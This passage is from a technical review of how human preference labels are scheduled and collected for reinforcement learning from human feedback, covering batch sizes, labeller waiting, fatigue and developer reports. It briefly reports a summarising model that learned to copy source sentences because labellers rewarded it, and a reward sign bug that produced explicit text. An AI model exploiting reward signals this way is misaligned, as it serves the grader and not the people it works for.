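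The tenfold saving was measured using the same program to supply the answers and to compare the models, so a language model that learned the program's peculiarities would score well even if people didn't share them. The simulated choices also follow the Bradley–Terry formula exactly, which the learned reward model assumes. People's answers are unlikely to fit it this well.

### What the waiting would add

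At 64 labels per update, 20,000 labels take about 313 successive rounds. Labels in the experiment arrived without delay, so more rounds added no waiting time. With people, the number of rounds could determine how long the project takes. The table compares the time spent waiting for labels with the time spent judging, assuming one minute to read and compare two responses.

| Method | Labels | Rounds | Judging | Waiting at one hour per round | Waiting at one day per round |
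|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online, 64 labels per round | 20,000 | 313 | 333 hours | 13 days | 10 months |
| Offline | 200,000 | 1 | 3,333 hours | 1 hour | 1 day |

The online method saves 3,000 hours of judging but adds about ten months of waiting if answers take a day. A developer who pays for every hour of judging and has no deadline would choose the online method. One with many labellers and a release date next month would have to choose the offline method. If answers take an hour, the online method is more practical, but people must be available day and night for almost two weeks.

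Asghari and colleagues also tested a periodic method that collects 400 batches of 64, or 25,600 labels, before each update. Collecting 200,000 labels takes about eight rounds, or roughly a week of waiting at one day per round. The periodic method did better than the offline method for the same number of labels, but worse than the method that chooses uncertain pairs. After every round, the periodic method retrains both the reward model and the language model from their original versions on all the data so far. The first round uses 25,600 labels, the second uses 51,200, and each later round adds another 25,600. Eight rounds therefore process about 4.5 times as much data as a single training run on the full set.

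Asghari and colleagues note that shorter periods improve the results but make the computing burdensome. A developer who retrained from scratch after every 64 labels would need 3,125 rounds to reach 200,000 labels, and would process more than 1,500 times as much data as in a single run. The online methods of Asghari and colleagues avoid this by adjusting the existing models, just as PEBBLE keeps training one policy.

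The reported experiments include no batch size between 64 and 25,600, a range many developers would probably want to use. The periodic and online methods also differ both in how often they update and in whether they start again from scratch, so the results don't show how much of the benefit requires frequent answers. If an incremental method with 1,280 labels per round needed 40,000 labels, twice as many as with rounds of 64, it would take 32 rounds. At one day per round, the project would wait about one month instead of ten, but people would spend another 333 hours judging. It is unknown whether doubling the labels would be enough.

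The program could also send new batches without waiting for earlier answers. If it sent 64 queries every hour and each batch came back a day later, all 313 batches would be finished in about two weeks. Whenever the model generated new responses, it would be missing the answers to the latest 24 batches, or about 1,500 comparisons. The periodic method can be missing far more than this near the end of a round, and it still did better than offline training. Delayed answers might therefore require relatively few extra labels, but this would need testing with a labeller that doesn't reply at once.

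## Studies with people: time per answer, waiting and fatigue in control and robotics

Programs supplied most of the answers in the experiments above. Christiano and colleagues also used human contractors, and in 2017 they published the contractors' instructions with the results, so their experiments are useful for studying how labellers spend their time.

### Contractors and a running agent

The contractors compared clips of one to two seconds and took three to five seconds per query on average. Each simulated robot task used 700 human answers and each Atari game used 5,500, so an experiment took between 30 minutes and five hours of a person's time. Before judging an Atari game, contractors played it for five minutes.

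Christiano and colleagues chose the clip length partly by timing people. People needed a while just to understand the situation in very short clips, while for longer clips the judging time grew in proportion to length. A longer clip gave more information per answer but less per frame, so they aimed for the shortest clips for which judging time was proportional to length.

On the robot tasks, human answers ranged from half as efficient as a program's to equally efficient, except on a four-legged robot, where they were better. This was apparently because the instructions told people to prefer clips in which the robot stood upright. On most Atari games, 5,500 human answers did about as well as 3,300 to 5,500 answers from a program. Each human result comes from a single run, and one of the researchers did the labelling for two of the robot tasks because time was short.

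Training and labelling ran in parallel, so the agent didn't have to stop for answers, but people still had to keep to a schedule. The program needed many answers early to get a usable reward estimate, and fewer later. For Atari, it started with 500 comparisons and then reduced the query rate roughly in inverse proportion to elapsed time. If training ran at a steady pace for 24 hours, the remaining 5,000 queries would come at about 870 an hour at first, which is as fast as one contractor could answer. By the end, they would come at about 80 an hour, or one every 45 seconds. Someone who answered every query as it came would do five hours of work but have to be available for all 24.

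The contractors instead signed up for time slots in a spreadsheet and answered at uneven rates. On a hopping robot, one contractor did not keep to the schedule, and the agent's progress became irregular. Christiano and colleagues suspect that uneven labelling also hurt the Atari results, because many answers given in one session all concern what the agent was doing at the time. Contractors also sometimes had to wait. If the server ran out of clips, they were instructed to wait a minute and refresh the page. Christiano and colleagues do not report how often this happened.

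Christiano and colleagues also tested a version that asked all its questions at the beginning of training. It performed poorly. In Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which led to endless rallies. They concluded that human feedback generally needs to be interleaved with training. A program answered the queries in this test, which compared only asking everything at the start with asking throughout training. Five or ten large batches spread over training might have avoided the endless rallies with far fewer interruptions.

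### Waiting for the next question

A person can also wait while the program computes the next query. In *Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, Bıyık and Sadigh (2018) measured this delay for a method that, like RPO, learns the weights of known features. The method keeps a large sample of weights that fit the answers so far. To choose a query, it searches all possible pairs of trajectories for the pair that would rule out the most of these weights whichever way the person answers. After each answer, it must draw a new sample of weights before it can choose the next query.

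Their batched version prepares 500,000 pairs of trajectories in advance. It picks the 200 most informative and reduces them to ten that differ from each other, since the ten most informative pairs would probably be near-duplicates. The most successful method repeatedly found the two most similar pairs and discarded the less informative one until ten were left.

The table shows the average computing time per query and what it would add up to over 150 queries.

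| Simulated task | One at a time | In batches of ten | 150 queries, one at a time | 150 queries in batches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | 79 s | 5.5 s | 3.3 hours | 14 minutes |
| Mountain car | 96 s | 3.8 s | 4.0 hours | 10 minutes |
| Tossing a ball | 149 s | 3.9 s | 6.2 hours | 10 minutes |
| Moon landing | 177 s | 4.1 s | 7.4 hours | 10 minutes |
| Swimming | 189 s | 4.1 s | 7.9 hours | 10 minutes |

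At five seconds per answer, judging would take less than 13 minutes. A person answering one question at a time would therefore spend almost the whole session waiting, even though the program trains no policy between questions.

Batching accounts for part of the difference, but only the batched version chose its queries from a prepared list, which Bıyık and Sadigh acknowledge may bias the comparison. On the driving task, choosing ten queries took about 55 seconds. If choosing one from the same list took equally long, the list would have cut the time per query from 79 seconds to 55, and batching would have cut it from 55 to 5.5. By the same reasoning, the list would account for a factor of almost four on the ball-tossing task, and batching for a factor of ten.

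Batching may require more questions. Bıyık and Sadigh prove that batches of ten need at most ten times as many queries as their guarantee for asking one at a time. Their proof assumes the worst case, in which the program learns nothing from nine of every ten questions. On the driving task, each useful answer would then take 105 seconds with batches, compared with 84 seconds with single queries (79 to compute and 5 to judge). If batching only doubled the number of queries, each useful answer would take 21 seconds.

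On an artificial test problem in simulation, the system learned the most per answer from single queries, less from batches and the least from random questions. But on simulated moon landing and ball tossing, it learned more per answer from batches than from single queries, perhaps because the search for each single query got stuck on poor choices.

Bıyık and Sadigh then had ten people answer 150 batched queries on driving and ball tossing. About 70 answers were enough for sensible driving and about 100 for reasonable tosses. Bıyık and Sadigh don't report how long people took to answer or had to wait, and none of the participants tried the slower version, so the hours in the table are computing times, not observed waits.

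Some questions were also harder than others. Several participants didn't know how to compare throws that landed between two baskets, and the program's estimates of their preferences remained less certain. Kaufmann, Ball and colleagues (2023), in *On the Challenges and Practices of Reinforcement Learning from Real Human Feedback*, cite a later study in which Bıyık and others found that this way of choosing queries produces harder questions than choosing by expected information. So a method that needs fewer answers can still take more of a person's time.

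### Where one question at a time works

Asking a person in every round is practical when the next behaviour is already available and the person is present anyway. In *Preference-Based Learning for Exoskeleton Gait Optimization*, for example, Tucker, Novoseller and colleagues (2019) adjusted the walking pattern of Atalante, a motorised exoskeleton that moves the wearer's legs, to make it as comfortable as possible.

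Three able-bodied people each did 20 walking trials. The program chose among 15 step lengths between 8 and 18 centimetres, using a stable gait that the researchers had computed beforehand for each length. After a trial, the wearer said whether it was better or worse than the previous one, and could also ask for longer or shorter steps. The program updated its estimate of how much the wearer liked each step length, drew one plausible set of values at random, and selected the gait that scored highest under those values. RPO uses the same kind of random draw, but here the inner solve only has to find the largest of 15 numbers.

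After five trials, the program had narrowed the choice to a small range of step lengths. After 20, each of the three people walked with the gaits that the program rated highest, average and lowest, without being told the ratings. All three people ranked the gaits in the same order as the program. One of them also did trials that varied two features at once, with 150 possible combinations of step length and duration and 90 of step length and width. Again, 20 trials were enough for the program's estimates to agree with a blind ranking.

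Batches would help little here. The wearer has to walk each gait before judging it, so running the behaviour and labelling it happen together. Tucker and colleagues also found that people had difficulty remembering more than two trials at once. A batch of ten gaits would save only a few quick updates, and the wearer would have to compare the tenth gait with the first.

The wearers decided when to end each trial, and the paper doesn't report how long the trials took. Its simple loop also depends on computing gaits in advance, which takes a long time. If the program had to generate a new gait after every answer, the wearer would have to stand in the machine and wait. A follow-up with six able-bodied people, *Human Preference-Based Learning for High-dimensional Optimization of Exoskeleton Walking Gaits* (2020), extended the approach to more gait features. It suggests next studying people with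 paraplegia, whose preferences probably differ, and notes that a wearer's preferences may change over time.

### Feedback while the agent acts

The methods so far ask about a stretch of behaviour after it has ended. Others need a person's judgement about individual moments.

In DAgger (dataset aggregation), introduced in 2011, an expert provides actions instead of preferences. An agent that only copies recorded demonstrations makes small mistakes that lead it into situations the expert never demonstrated, where it makes larger ones. With DAgger, the agent acts, the expert gives the correct action for each state it reached, and the agent retrains on all the answers collected so far before acting again. At ten actions per second, ten minutes of driving would require 6,000 answers from the expert.

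HG-DAgger, a variant of DAgger, lets the expert decide when to step in. Muraleedharan and Anamika J H (2025), in *Selective Progress-Aware Querying for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, point out that this reduces the number of labels but still requires someone to watch continuously. An expert who corrects a robot for only one minute in an hour still spends the whole hour on the task.

Other methods have people score the agent as it moves. In TAMER (2009), the trainer gives a positive, neutral or negative signal, which the program treats as a reward for what the agent has just done. Scores arrive a little late because people need time to react. COACH, proposed in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, treats a score as a judgement of whether an action was better or worse than the agent's usual behaviour. A trainer can therefore praise an action early on and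 stop praising it later, when the agent should already know it.

Ji and Chen (2025), in *Pref-GUIDE*, looked for this kind of inconsistency in existing recordings of 50 people. Each person had scored an agent on a continuous scale, for five minutes in a bowling game and for ten minutes each in a treasure hunt and a game of hide-and-seek. Very similar clips often received quite different scores at different times, though this was less obvious in bowling. Ji and Chen think people first reward an agent for exploring and later expect it to reach the goal. Lapses of attention or fatigue could produce the same pattern, and the analysis doesn't separate them from changing expectations.

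Their remedy is to turn the scores into comparisons, but only between moments close together. Ten consecutive scores cover five seconds, during which a person's standards probably don't change much. If the first clip scored 0.6 and the third 0.2, the program records a preference for the first. If two scores differ by less than 5 percent of the full range, it records a tie. Ten scores produce 45 comparisons without any extra work for the person. If the window moves forward one score at a time, ten minutes of scoring yields about 10,800 different comparisons, which would take 15 hours to collect separately at five seconds each. But they contain much less information than 10,800 separate judgements, because they all come from the same 1,200 scores. The conversion also doesn't correct for reaction time, so someone who reacts a second late is still scoring what happened two clips earlier.

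After the person left, the agents kept training on the learned reward for 15 minutes in bowling and 50 minutes in the other games. With scores from the 15 people who did best on cognitive tests, learning from the comparisons produced better agents than learning to predict the scores directly. With scores from all 50 people, it produced slightly worse agents on the treasure hunt. Ji and Chen then trained a separate reward model for each person and let the 50 models vote on every comparison. This worked best overall, and in the two harder games it beat a reward written by experts.

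The voting method takes far more human time than training an agent with one person. In the treasure hunt, 50 people gave more than eight hours of attention in total, compared with ten minutes for one person. But they could all work at the same time with their own agents, so collecting the scores could take only ten minutes. Pooling everyone's scores to train one model worked less well in the two harder games, which suggests that the voting helped and not only the additional data.

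### Rationing the questions

Instead of asking at every step, a program can save its questions for when learning goes badly. Muraleedharan and Anamika J H propose a rule for this called SPARQ. It allows a question only if all of these conditions hold:

- The agent's performance has dropped by more than a set amount, or has not improved for a set number of steps.
- The question budget is not used up.
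- A cooldown period since the last question has passed.

The labeller then supplies a better action, which the agent carries out. In the experiment, a simulated robot arm learned to pick up a cube over 50,000 time steps.

| When the program asks | Success | Share of the budget used |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 61% | 0% |
| At every step | 100% | 26.6% |
| At random | 100% | 12.6% |
| SPARQ | 100% | 13.2% |

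SPARQ asked half as many questions as a method that asked at every step, but asking at random times succeeded just as often with slightly fewer questions. The saving therefore came from asking less often, and there is no evidence that SPARQ chose better moments to ask. Muraleedharan and Anamika J H say random timing did well because the task was simple, and argue that SPARQ's steadier rate of questions would tire people less. The paper calls the labeller a "human oracle" but describes no participants, so a program probably gave the answers and the argument about fatigue is untested.

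The task was also very short. The reported figures imply a budget of five questions per attempt, but asking at every step used only 1.33 on average, so a typical attempt lasted one or two steps. On a longer task, a robot might stop halfway through a movement to ask for help, and if the person took an hour to answer, it would have to hold the cube until then. A cooldown limits how often the robot asks but doesn't make the timing predictable, so someone still has to be on call.

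The rule also doesn't reliably end the questions. Once the robot always succeeds, it can't improve, so the "no improvement" condition keeps being met. SPARQ continued to ask occasional questions after it had learned the task, and Muraleedharan and Anamika J H suggest adding a check that stops the questions once success is high enough.

### One participant online, 62 offline

How the researcher collects answers affects how many people can take part. Bewley and Lecue (2022), in *Interpretable Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Tree-Structured Reward Functions*, collected answers from people in two ways. Their method learns a reward as a small decision tree, which a person can read to see what the agent is rewarded for. Every test used 600 to 620 labels, or about an hour of human time.

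For the offline test, the researchers recorded all the behaviour first and collected the labels in a survey, so 62 people could take part. If the participants shared the work equally, each judged about ten pairs per task. Agents trained on their labels did well at landing a spacecraft and balancing a pendulum but failed at a maze and at driving a small robot car. When a program labelled the same recordings, the agents learned all four tasks reasonably well. The participants had ranked the landing and balancing tasks as easier to judge than the other two.

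In the maze, the agent had to get past lava to reach food. Most recorded trajectories that reached the top third of the maze went on to the food, so the program gave a high reward for the whole area, and the agent often stopped there without reaching the food. Nobody could correct this because the labelling had ended before the agent learned to do it.

For the online test, a person had to judge new behaviour while the agent trained. Bewley and Lecue used a single participant and only two tasks because the experiment was laborious. They initially collected all the labels during the first 100 trajectories and then fixed the reward. The spacecraft learned to get close to the ground at any speed, and it crashed as training continued. They then repeated both tasks with the same number of labels spread over more of the training. This let the participant respond to problems as they appeared, and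 the agents did almost as well as agents trained on the true reward.

This supports the simulation results on outdated data, with a human labeller, and shows that the timing of the labels can matter even when their number stays the same. The evidence is thin, because there was only one run for each setting and the participant had already practised on the earlier runs. Spreading out the labels also requires the person to be available for longer to do the same hour of work.

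The sessions in this method grow over time. If the program collects 600 labels in total over ten sessions, one after every tenth trajectory, its formula assigns 5 labels to the first session and about 115 to the last. Bewley and Lecue designed it this way because early trajectories would otherwise appear in too many comparisons. Christiano and colleagues instead asked most often at the beginning. Neither group tested which schedule is better for the people giving the labels.

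### Why fatigue remains unmeasured

Kaufmann, Ball and colleagues say studies with people are scarce mainly because they are expensive and difficult to run, and suspect that many reinforcement learning researchers also lack experience with them. Online learning adds a practical problem because the program creates its questions during training, while ordinary labelling projects start with a finished set of questions. The studies they surveyed generally had fewer than 20 labellers.

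| Study | People | Answers | Time reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano and colleagues | Contractors and researchers | 700 per robot task, 5,500 per Atari game | 30 minutes to 5 hours per experiment |
| Bıyık and Sadigh | 10 | 150 queries | None |
| Tucker and colleagues | 3 | 20 trials each, more for one person | None |
| Bewley and Lecue, offline | 62 | 600–620 per task | About 1 hour in total per task |
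| Bewley and Lecue, online | 1 | 600–620 per run | About 1 hour per run |
| Ji and Chen | 50, from earlier recordings | Continuous scores | 5 or 10 minutes per game |

None of these studies reports measuring fatigue or how long people waited. Kaufmann, Ball and colleagues knew of no study that had quantified fatigue in reinforcement learning, but they cite research in which people's answers changed severely towards the end of surveys. People can also improve with practice, since the queries are repetitive and the task is often unfamiliar at first. An average over a whole session could therefore hide the effects of both fatigue and practice.

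They recommend measuring labelling time as well as counting labels, because some kinds of question yield more information per minute. In one study they describe, people moved a slider to show how strongly they preferred one option. The slider was slightly harder to use than choosing an option or declining to choose, but the program learned significantly more. In another, people also marked the part of the image that mattered, which took little extra effort and reduced the number of samples needed. These richer answers would be particularly useful when each round takes a long time.

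Fatigue also affects how large a batch should be. Suppose a labeller gets 10 percent of close comparisons wrong through carelessness at first, and 20 percent after an hour. The information in each answer is proportional to (1 − 2p)², where p is the error rate, so it falls from 0.64 to 0.36 of its error-free value. The program would then need almost 1.8 times as many answers to learn the same amount. At five seconds per query, a batch of 1,000 takes one person about 83 minutes, long enough for fatigue to matter. Four people could judge 250 queries each in 21 minutes, if they agree about what they want.

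## Field reports: how language-model developers schedule human labels

Developers of language models usually split each batch among many labellers so that no one person has to concentrate for long. Getting reliable answers back in time for training is harder. The clearest early account is OpenAI's *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019), in which people judged a model's latest responses while it trained.

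### Labelling during training

Ziegler and colleagues used a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2 for four tasks. Two involved continuing a passage from a book, either in a happy tone or with vivid physical description. The other two involved summarising Reddit posts (from the TL;DR dataset) or news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail. Labellers from the data company Scale AI saw four responses at a time and picked the best, which made better use of the time they spent reading the original text.

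The program had to have enough labels before it could continue training. Each training run had two million episodes, and in each episode the model wrote one response. Before episode n, the program needed at least

l(n) = N₀ + (N − N₀)(1 − (1 − n/2,000,000)²)

labels, where N₀ is the number collected before training and N is the total for the run. If it had fewer, training paused. To make pauses less likely, the program always kept at least 1,000 queries waiting with the labellers. It trained the reward model once before the first episode and 19 more times during the run, each time starting again from the original language model and using all the labels so far.

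This schedule needs most of the labels early. Suppose N₀ is 10,000 and N is 60,000. Halfway through training, the program already needs 47,500 labels. At the start it needs one new label for every 20 episodes, so the 1,000 waiting queries cover only the next 20,000 episodes, or 1 percent of the run. If the run would take two days without pauses, answers would have to arrive within half an hour. With a one-day turnaround, the program would receive only about 1,000 labels per day, and the remaining 50,000 would take seven weeks. Scale therefore had to change its usual quality checks to return answers very quickly.

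### Were fresh labels worth it?

For comparison, Ziegler and colleagues also trained models offline, using only labels on responses from the original model. Labellers then compared the online and offline models on 1,024 texts per task, with a majority of three people deciding each comparison.

| Task | Labels | Online model preferred | Offline model preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Happy continuations | 5,000 | 50% | 50% |
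| Vivid descriptions | 5,000 | 52% | 48% |
| Summaries of Reddit posts | 60,000 | 64% | 36% |
| Summaries of news articles | 60,000 | 65% | 35% |

The introduction to the same paper gives 71 percent for the Reddit posts, which conflicts with the 64 percent in its results.

Online labelling made no real difference on the style tasks, perhaps because they were easy to learn. Models trained on 5,000 labels did about as well as those trained on 20,000. In terms of the coverage theory described earlier, the original model's responses may already have included enough good examples to learn from.

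The online advantage on summaries is less certain than it looks in the table. With 1,024 texts, chance in the judging could shift the result by only a few percentage points, but two training runs with the same settings can produce quite different models, and repeating a run with human labellers is expensive. On the Reddit posts, for example, labellers preferred the model trained on 60,000 labels to the one trained on 30,000 only 40 percent of the time. Doubling the labels shouldn't make a model worse, so differences between runs can apparently be almost as large as the online advantage. Ziegler and colleagues also scored the news summaries with ROUGE, which measures how much their wording overlaps with a human-written summary. The online model scored about three points higher, but they warn that this gap may be largely noise.

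### What went wrong

Ziegler and colleagues describe three difficulties with online labelling. First, label collection, reward model training and policy training all had to run together, and a bug in one could break the whole run. Second, debugging was slow because they often had to switch to offline training to find a problem and then switch back. Third, quality control was difficult because the reward model might already have learned from a careless worker's answers by the time Scale identified that person.

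Scale checked its workers by mixing in test questions on which several trusted labellers had agreed. These questions used responses from the original model. As training changed the model's style, the test questions began to stand out from the real ones, so a worker could in principle have spotted them and taken care only with those. A developer who collects labels in batches has time to prepare new test questions for each batch.

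The labellers' answers were unreliable. When two labellers chose among the same four summaries of a Reddit post, they picked the same one 46 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for random choices. Two of the researchers agreed 61 percent of the time.

The summarising models also learned to copy whole sentences from the original text, which nobody had intended. With 60,000 labels, they did this 71 percent of the time for Reddit posts and 98 percent for news. Labellers preferred these summaries to ones written by people on 96 percent of the Reddit posts and 84 percent of the news articles. They liked the first three sentences of the original text even better. The instructions told labellers to penalise inaccurate summaries but didn't mention copying. Ziegler and colleagues suspect that some labellers looked for copied sentences because this was a quick way to check accuracy.

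Ziegler and colleagues say they failed to catch the model's habit of copying because online collection had made quality control harder. Fresh labels can correct a model only if the labellers object to what it is doing. These labellers approved of copying, so more labels on the latest responses only reinforced the habit.

In another run, a bug reversed the sign of the reward, and the model learned to produce sexually explicit text, which labellers rated worst. The researchers were asleep and noticed the problem only after training had finished. They suggest letting any labeller stop the training process.

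For future work, they recommended collecting labels in batches and keeping the reward model fixed while the policy trains. People can then take much longer to return their answers without holding up a training run.

Ziegler and colleagues did not test batched training on their own tasks, though they cite earlier dialogue research in which batched and online training performed similarly in simulation. Their offline experiment also doesn't show how much a slower process would improve the labels, because they had Scale return even the offline labels quickly. They had expected online collection to be crucial.

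### Weekly batches at Anthropic and Meta

*Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model* (2024) also argues for batches, because updating a large language model takes so much computation that each update should follow many new labels. Two developers have described weekly schedules.

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how Anthropic had crowdworkers chat with a 52-billion-parameter model and choose the better of two responses at each turn. In the last phase, Anthropic trained new reward models and policies roughly once a week for about five weeks, collecting 22,000 comparisons, or about 4,400 a week. Each time, it added the new comparisons to the old ones and trained new models instead of continuing with the previous ones. Crowdworkers could keep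 chatting with existing models while the next ones trained.

Bai and colleagues wanted fresh data because their reward models became less reliable as responses improved. A reward model trained on all the data correctly predicted people's choices 74 percent of the time for responses from the earliest models, but only 67 percent for responses from the latest. Reinforcement learning also tends to make a model's responses more alike, so Anthropic often offered crowdworkers several versions of the model at once.

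To test whether fresher data helped, Bai and colleagues trained one model on about 44,000 early comparisons and another on a mixture of the same size. A third of the mixture came from the early models, a third from the weekly phase, and a third from an intermediate phase in which a reward model selected the best of several responses, usually 16. All other settings were the same, and crowdworkers clearly preferred the model trained on the mixture.

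This is better evidence than most developers publish, because the number of labels stayed the same. It shows a benefit from labelling the responses of better models, but not that the updates had to be weekly. Two monthly updates might have worked as well. The group of crowdworkers also changed during the project, and Bai and colleagues think its quality probably improved, so the later labels may have been better for reasons unrelated to the models.

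Even with weekly updates, labellers sometimes had to wait for the next response. Crowdworkers told Anthropic that conversations were slower when the program generated several responses and chose the best, and Anthropic increased their pay accordingly.

Meta collected labels on a much larger scale for the chat version of Llama 2. *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) reports 1,418,091 comparisons in 14 weekly batches. The first batch had 5,561 and the last had 249,356. At one minute per comparison, the last batch would keep about 100 people busy for a 40-hour week, not counting time spent writing prompts. Touvron and colleagues attribute the growth to hiring more annotators and their becoming faster with practice.

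Meta trained five successive versions of the model on the 14 batches, so it updated the model less often than it collected labels. For most versions, it generated several responses to each prompt and trained the model on the one that the reward model scored highest. In the last version, it added PPO. One PPO iteration on the largest model took about 330 seconds, and training took 200 to 400 iterations, or 18 to 37 hours, which is well under a week. A separate 18-hour run after each of the 1.4 million comparisons would have taken almost 3,000 years.

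As the model improved, annotators found its responses harder to tell apart. They rated how much better the preferred response was, and the share of pairs rated "negligibly better" or "unsure" rose sharply over the 14 weeks. On Meta's test comparisons for helpfulness, its reward model predicted the annotator's choice 81 percent of the time when one response was significantly better, but only 55 percent when the difference was negligible. Some of the additional labels may therefore have contributed little to training.

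Training only on fresh responses also caused a problem. When Meta trained the third version of its model on responses from the second version alone, the third version became worse at writing rhyming poems. Meta then included the best responses from all earlier versions, which Touvron and colleagues say fixed the problem. Old examples of good behaviour can stop a model from forgetting a skill, even if old comparisons of bad behaviour may be of little use.

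### More recent schedules and what developers leave out

An explicit schedule for collecting human labels for a current model is hard to find. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, writes that large technology companies often keep leading research hidden. He also describes preference training as one of three main methods that developers now use after a model's initial training. The newest of these methods rewards answers that a program can verify, such as solutions to mathematics problems, so training on these tasks doesn't have to wait for a person's judgement.

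*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes in detail how Meta improved the models behind user-created AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Meta tied each labelling cycle to a release instead of the calendar. After deploying a model, it collected conversations and judgements, trained new reward models on them, and used those to train the next chat model. It went through 15 versions between January 2024 and September 2025, or about one every six weeks. This is slower than Anthropic's weekly cadence, but each cycle also had to produce a model good enough to release.

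Some of the labelling in this project doesn't need a running model, because annotators can judge the final response in a recorded conversation at any time. In other sessions they chat with a character and judge each reply as it appears, so they have to wait for the model to write it.

Published label counts understate how much work people do. Ziegler and colleagues counted only the labels they used, leaving out test questions and the answers they discarded from unreliable workers. They say this extra work can easily exceed the labelling itself in a short training run. Bai and colleagues left out every comparison in which the crowdworker expressed only the weakest preference, although a worker had read those responses too.

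Other researchers can't easily check any of these schedules. *RLHF Workflow* (2024) points out that the data, models and training details behind Llama 2 and Anthropic's Claude are not fully accessible. Repeating Meta's project with monthly instead of weekly batches would be expensive, and neither Touvron and colleagues nor Bai and colleagues report a comparison between schedules. Companies also have more reason to publish a process that led to a good product than one that failed, so Ziegler and colleagues' account of their mistakes is particularly useful.

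### Letting a model answer the queries

A developer can avoid waiting for people by having another language model compare the responses. Researchers call this reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF). If that model takes five seconds per comparison and can label a whole batch in parallel, the 313 rounds in the earlier Google DeepMind example would add 26 minutes of waiting, compared with ten months for people who reply the next day.

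Language models are also cheaper labellers than people. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a handbook for developers, says human labels cost $2 to $5 per comparison, with three people judging each pair. It estimates that a language model costs about a tenth as much and agrees with people 85 to 90 percent of the time. The handbook gives no source for these prices, so they are a rough guide.

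| Labels | People | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | $40,000–100,000 | $4,000–10,000 |
| 200,000 | $400,000–1,000,000 | $40,000–100,000 |

At these prices, 200,000 labels from a model cost the same as 20,000 from people. Model labels could therefore make up for the tenfold disadvantage of offline training in the Google DeepMind experiment, but only if the model's judgements are as good as people's.

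The agreement figure may be too optimistic for difficult comparisons. Touvron and colleagues found that GPT-4 chose the same response as the annotators in Meta's test comparisons only 59 percent of the time for helpfulness and 58 percent for safety. Newer models may do better, but people disagree about many of these pairs too. Bai and colleagues found that Anthropic's researchers agreed with its crowdworkers only about 63 percent of the time.

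The handbook recommends discarding pairs on which fewer than 70 percent of the annotators agree. With three annotators, this keeps only the pairs on which all three agree. A model would agree with people more often on those pairs, but they are also the ones for which a developer needs help least.

Collecting more labels can make up for random mistakes, such as those of a tired labeller, but not for a consistent bias. If a labelling model gets one comparison in ten wrong because it always favours the longer response, the reward model will learn to favour length, and more labels from the same source will not correct it. People can share a bias too, as the summarising experiment showed, but a developer can at least recruit different people.

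### Asking a person only about the uncertain cases

ROVED, the robot-learning method that Ghosh and colleagues propose, combines cheap labels with reliable ones. The cheap labeller is a *vision-language embedding model*, which measures how well an image matches a written description. For a task such as "open the door", the program adds up the scores for all the images in each clip and prefers the clip with the higher total. These labels are often too crude for tasks that require precise movements, so the program compares each of them with the reward model's prediction:

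- If the reward model roughly agrees with the label, the program keeps it.
- If the reward model gives the label a probability of less than one in a thousand, the program reverses it.
- For the pairs in between, the program can ask a more reliable labeller, either a person or a large vision-language model.

The program labels 128 pairs every 3,000 time steps and sends at most a quarter of them to the reliable labeller. It also uses the reliable answers to improve the embedding model. When Ghosh and colleagues skipped this step, the success rate rose at first and then fell.

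Ghosh and colleagues tested ROVED on eight simulated robot-arm tasks. On most of them, it matched PEBBLE with half as many reliable answers, and it needed 80 percent fewer to learn to open a drawer. An embedding model that had already learned one task helped with related ones, and in the best case this cut the number of answers from 25,000 to 2,500. They don't report using any human labellers, so it is unclear how well the method would handle people's mistakes.

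Ghosh and colleagues report that the embedding model takes less than 0.009 seconds per label and a large vision-language model takes about five seconds. They describe the difference as more than three orders of magnitude, which would be a factor of over 1,000, but their figures support a factor of about 560.

If a person were the reliable labeller, ROVED would reduce labelling far more than it would reduce waiting. It collects 250 answers at the start and then at most 32 in each session, so it needs at least 71 further sessions to reach 2,500. At five seconds per answer, the person would need less than three minutes for each session, but if each session's answers came back the next day, the sessions would take ten weeks.

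The filter can also miss mistakes that the embedding model and the reward model share. The reward model learns partly from the embedding model's labels, so it can learn their errors too. If both models wrongly give a higher score to a robot hand that hovers near the door handle, the program treats the label as reliable and doesn't ask a person to check it.

### Learning from what users do

A company with a popular product can also learn from its users' behaviour without asking them to compare anything. Nie and colleagues trained models to predict whether a user would send another message within ten minutes, react with an emoji or write feedback. These signals are plentiful because Meta's apps produce millions of conversations.

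But the signals are hard to interpret. Someone may stop chatting because a reply was dull, because it answered their question or because they had something else to do. Users also usually see only one reply, so their reaction doesn't show whether they would have preferred another. Nie and colleagues found the signals noisy even after extensive filtering, and relied on only two, continued conversation and thumbs-up reactions, to help select responses for training. Comparisons by trained annotators remained the main source of reward. Nie and colleagues consider it an open question how to use behavioural signals effectively in reinforcement learning.

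Developers who learn from users also have to wait, because people can react to a new model only after its release. Meta tested each new model on randomly selected users for seven days. Seven of the eight models it released after the public launch increased engagement, by up to 8.8 percent on a measure of how widely people used the characters and up to 19.4 percent on a measure of how deeply they engaged. The tests had a control group, so they are good evidence that the new models caused these increases. But each new model differed from the old one in several ways, so the tests can't show how much the fresh labels or the behavioural signals contributed.

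Engagement is also a different goal from that of most of the earlier experiments, where people said which behaviour was better. Meta benefits when people chat for longer, whether or not they would later say the time was well spent.

Exploration is also harder in a live product, because a user who came for a conversation has to put up with a bad exploratory response, while a paid labeller can reject it and move on to the next pair.
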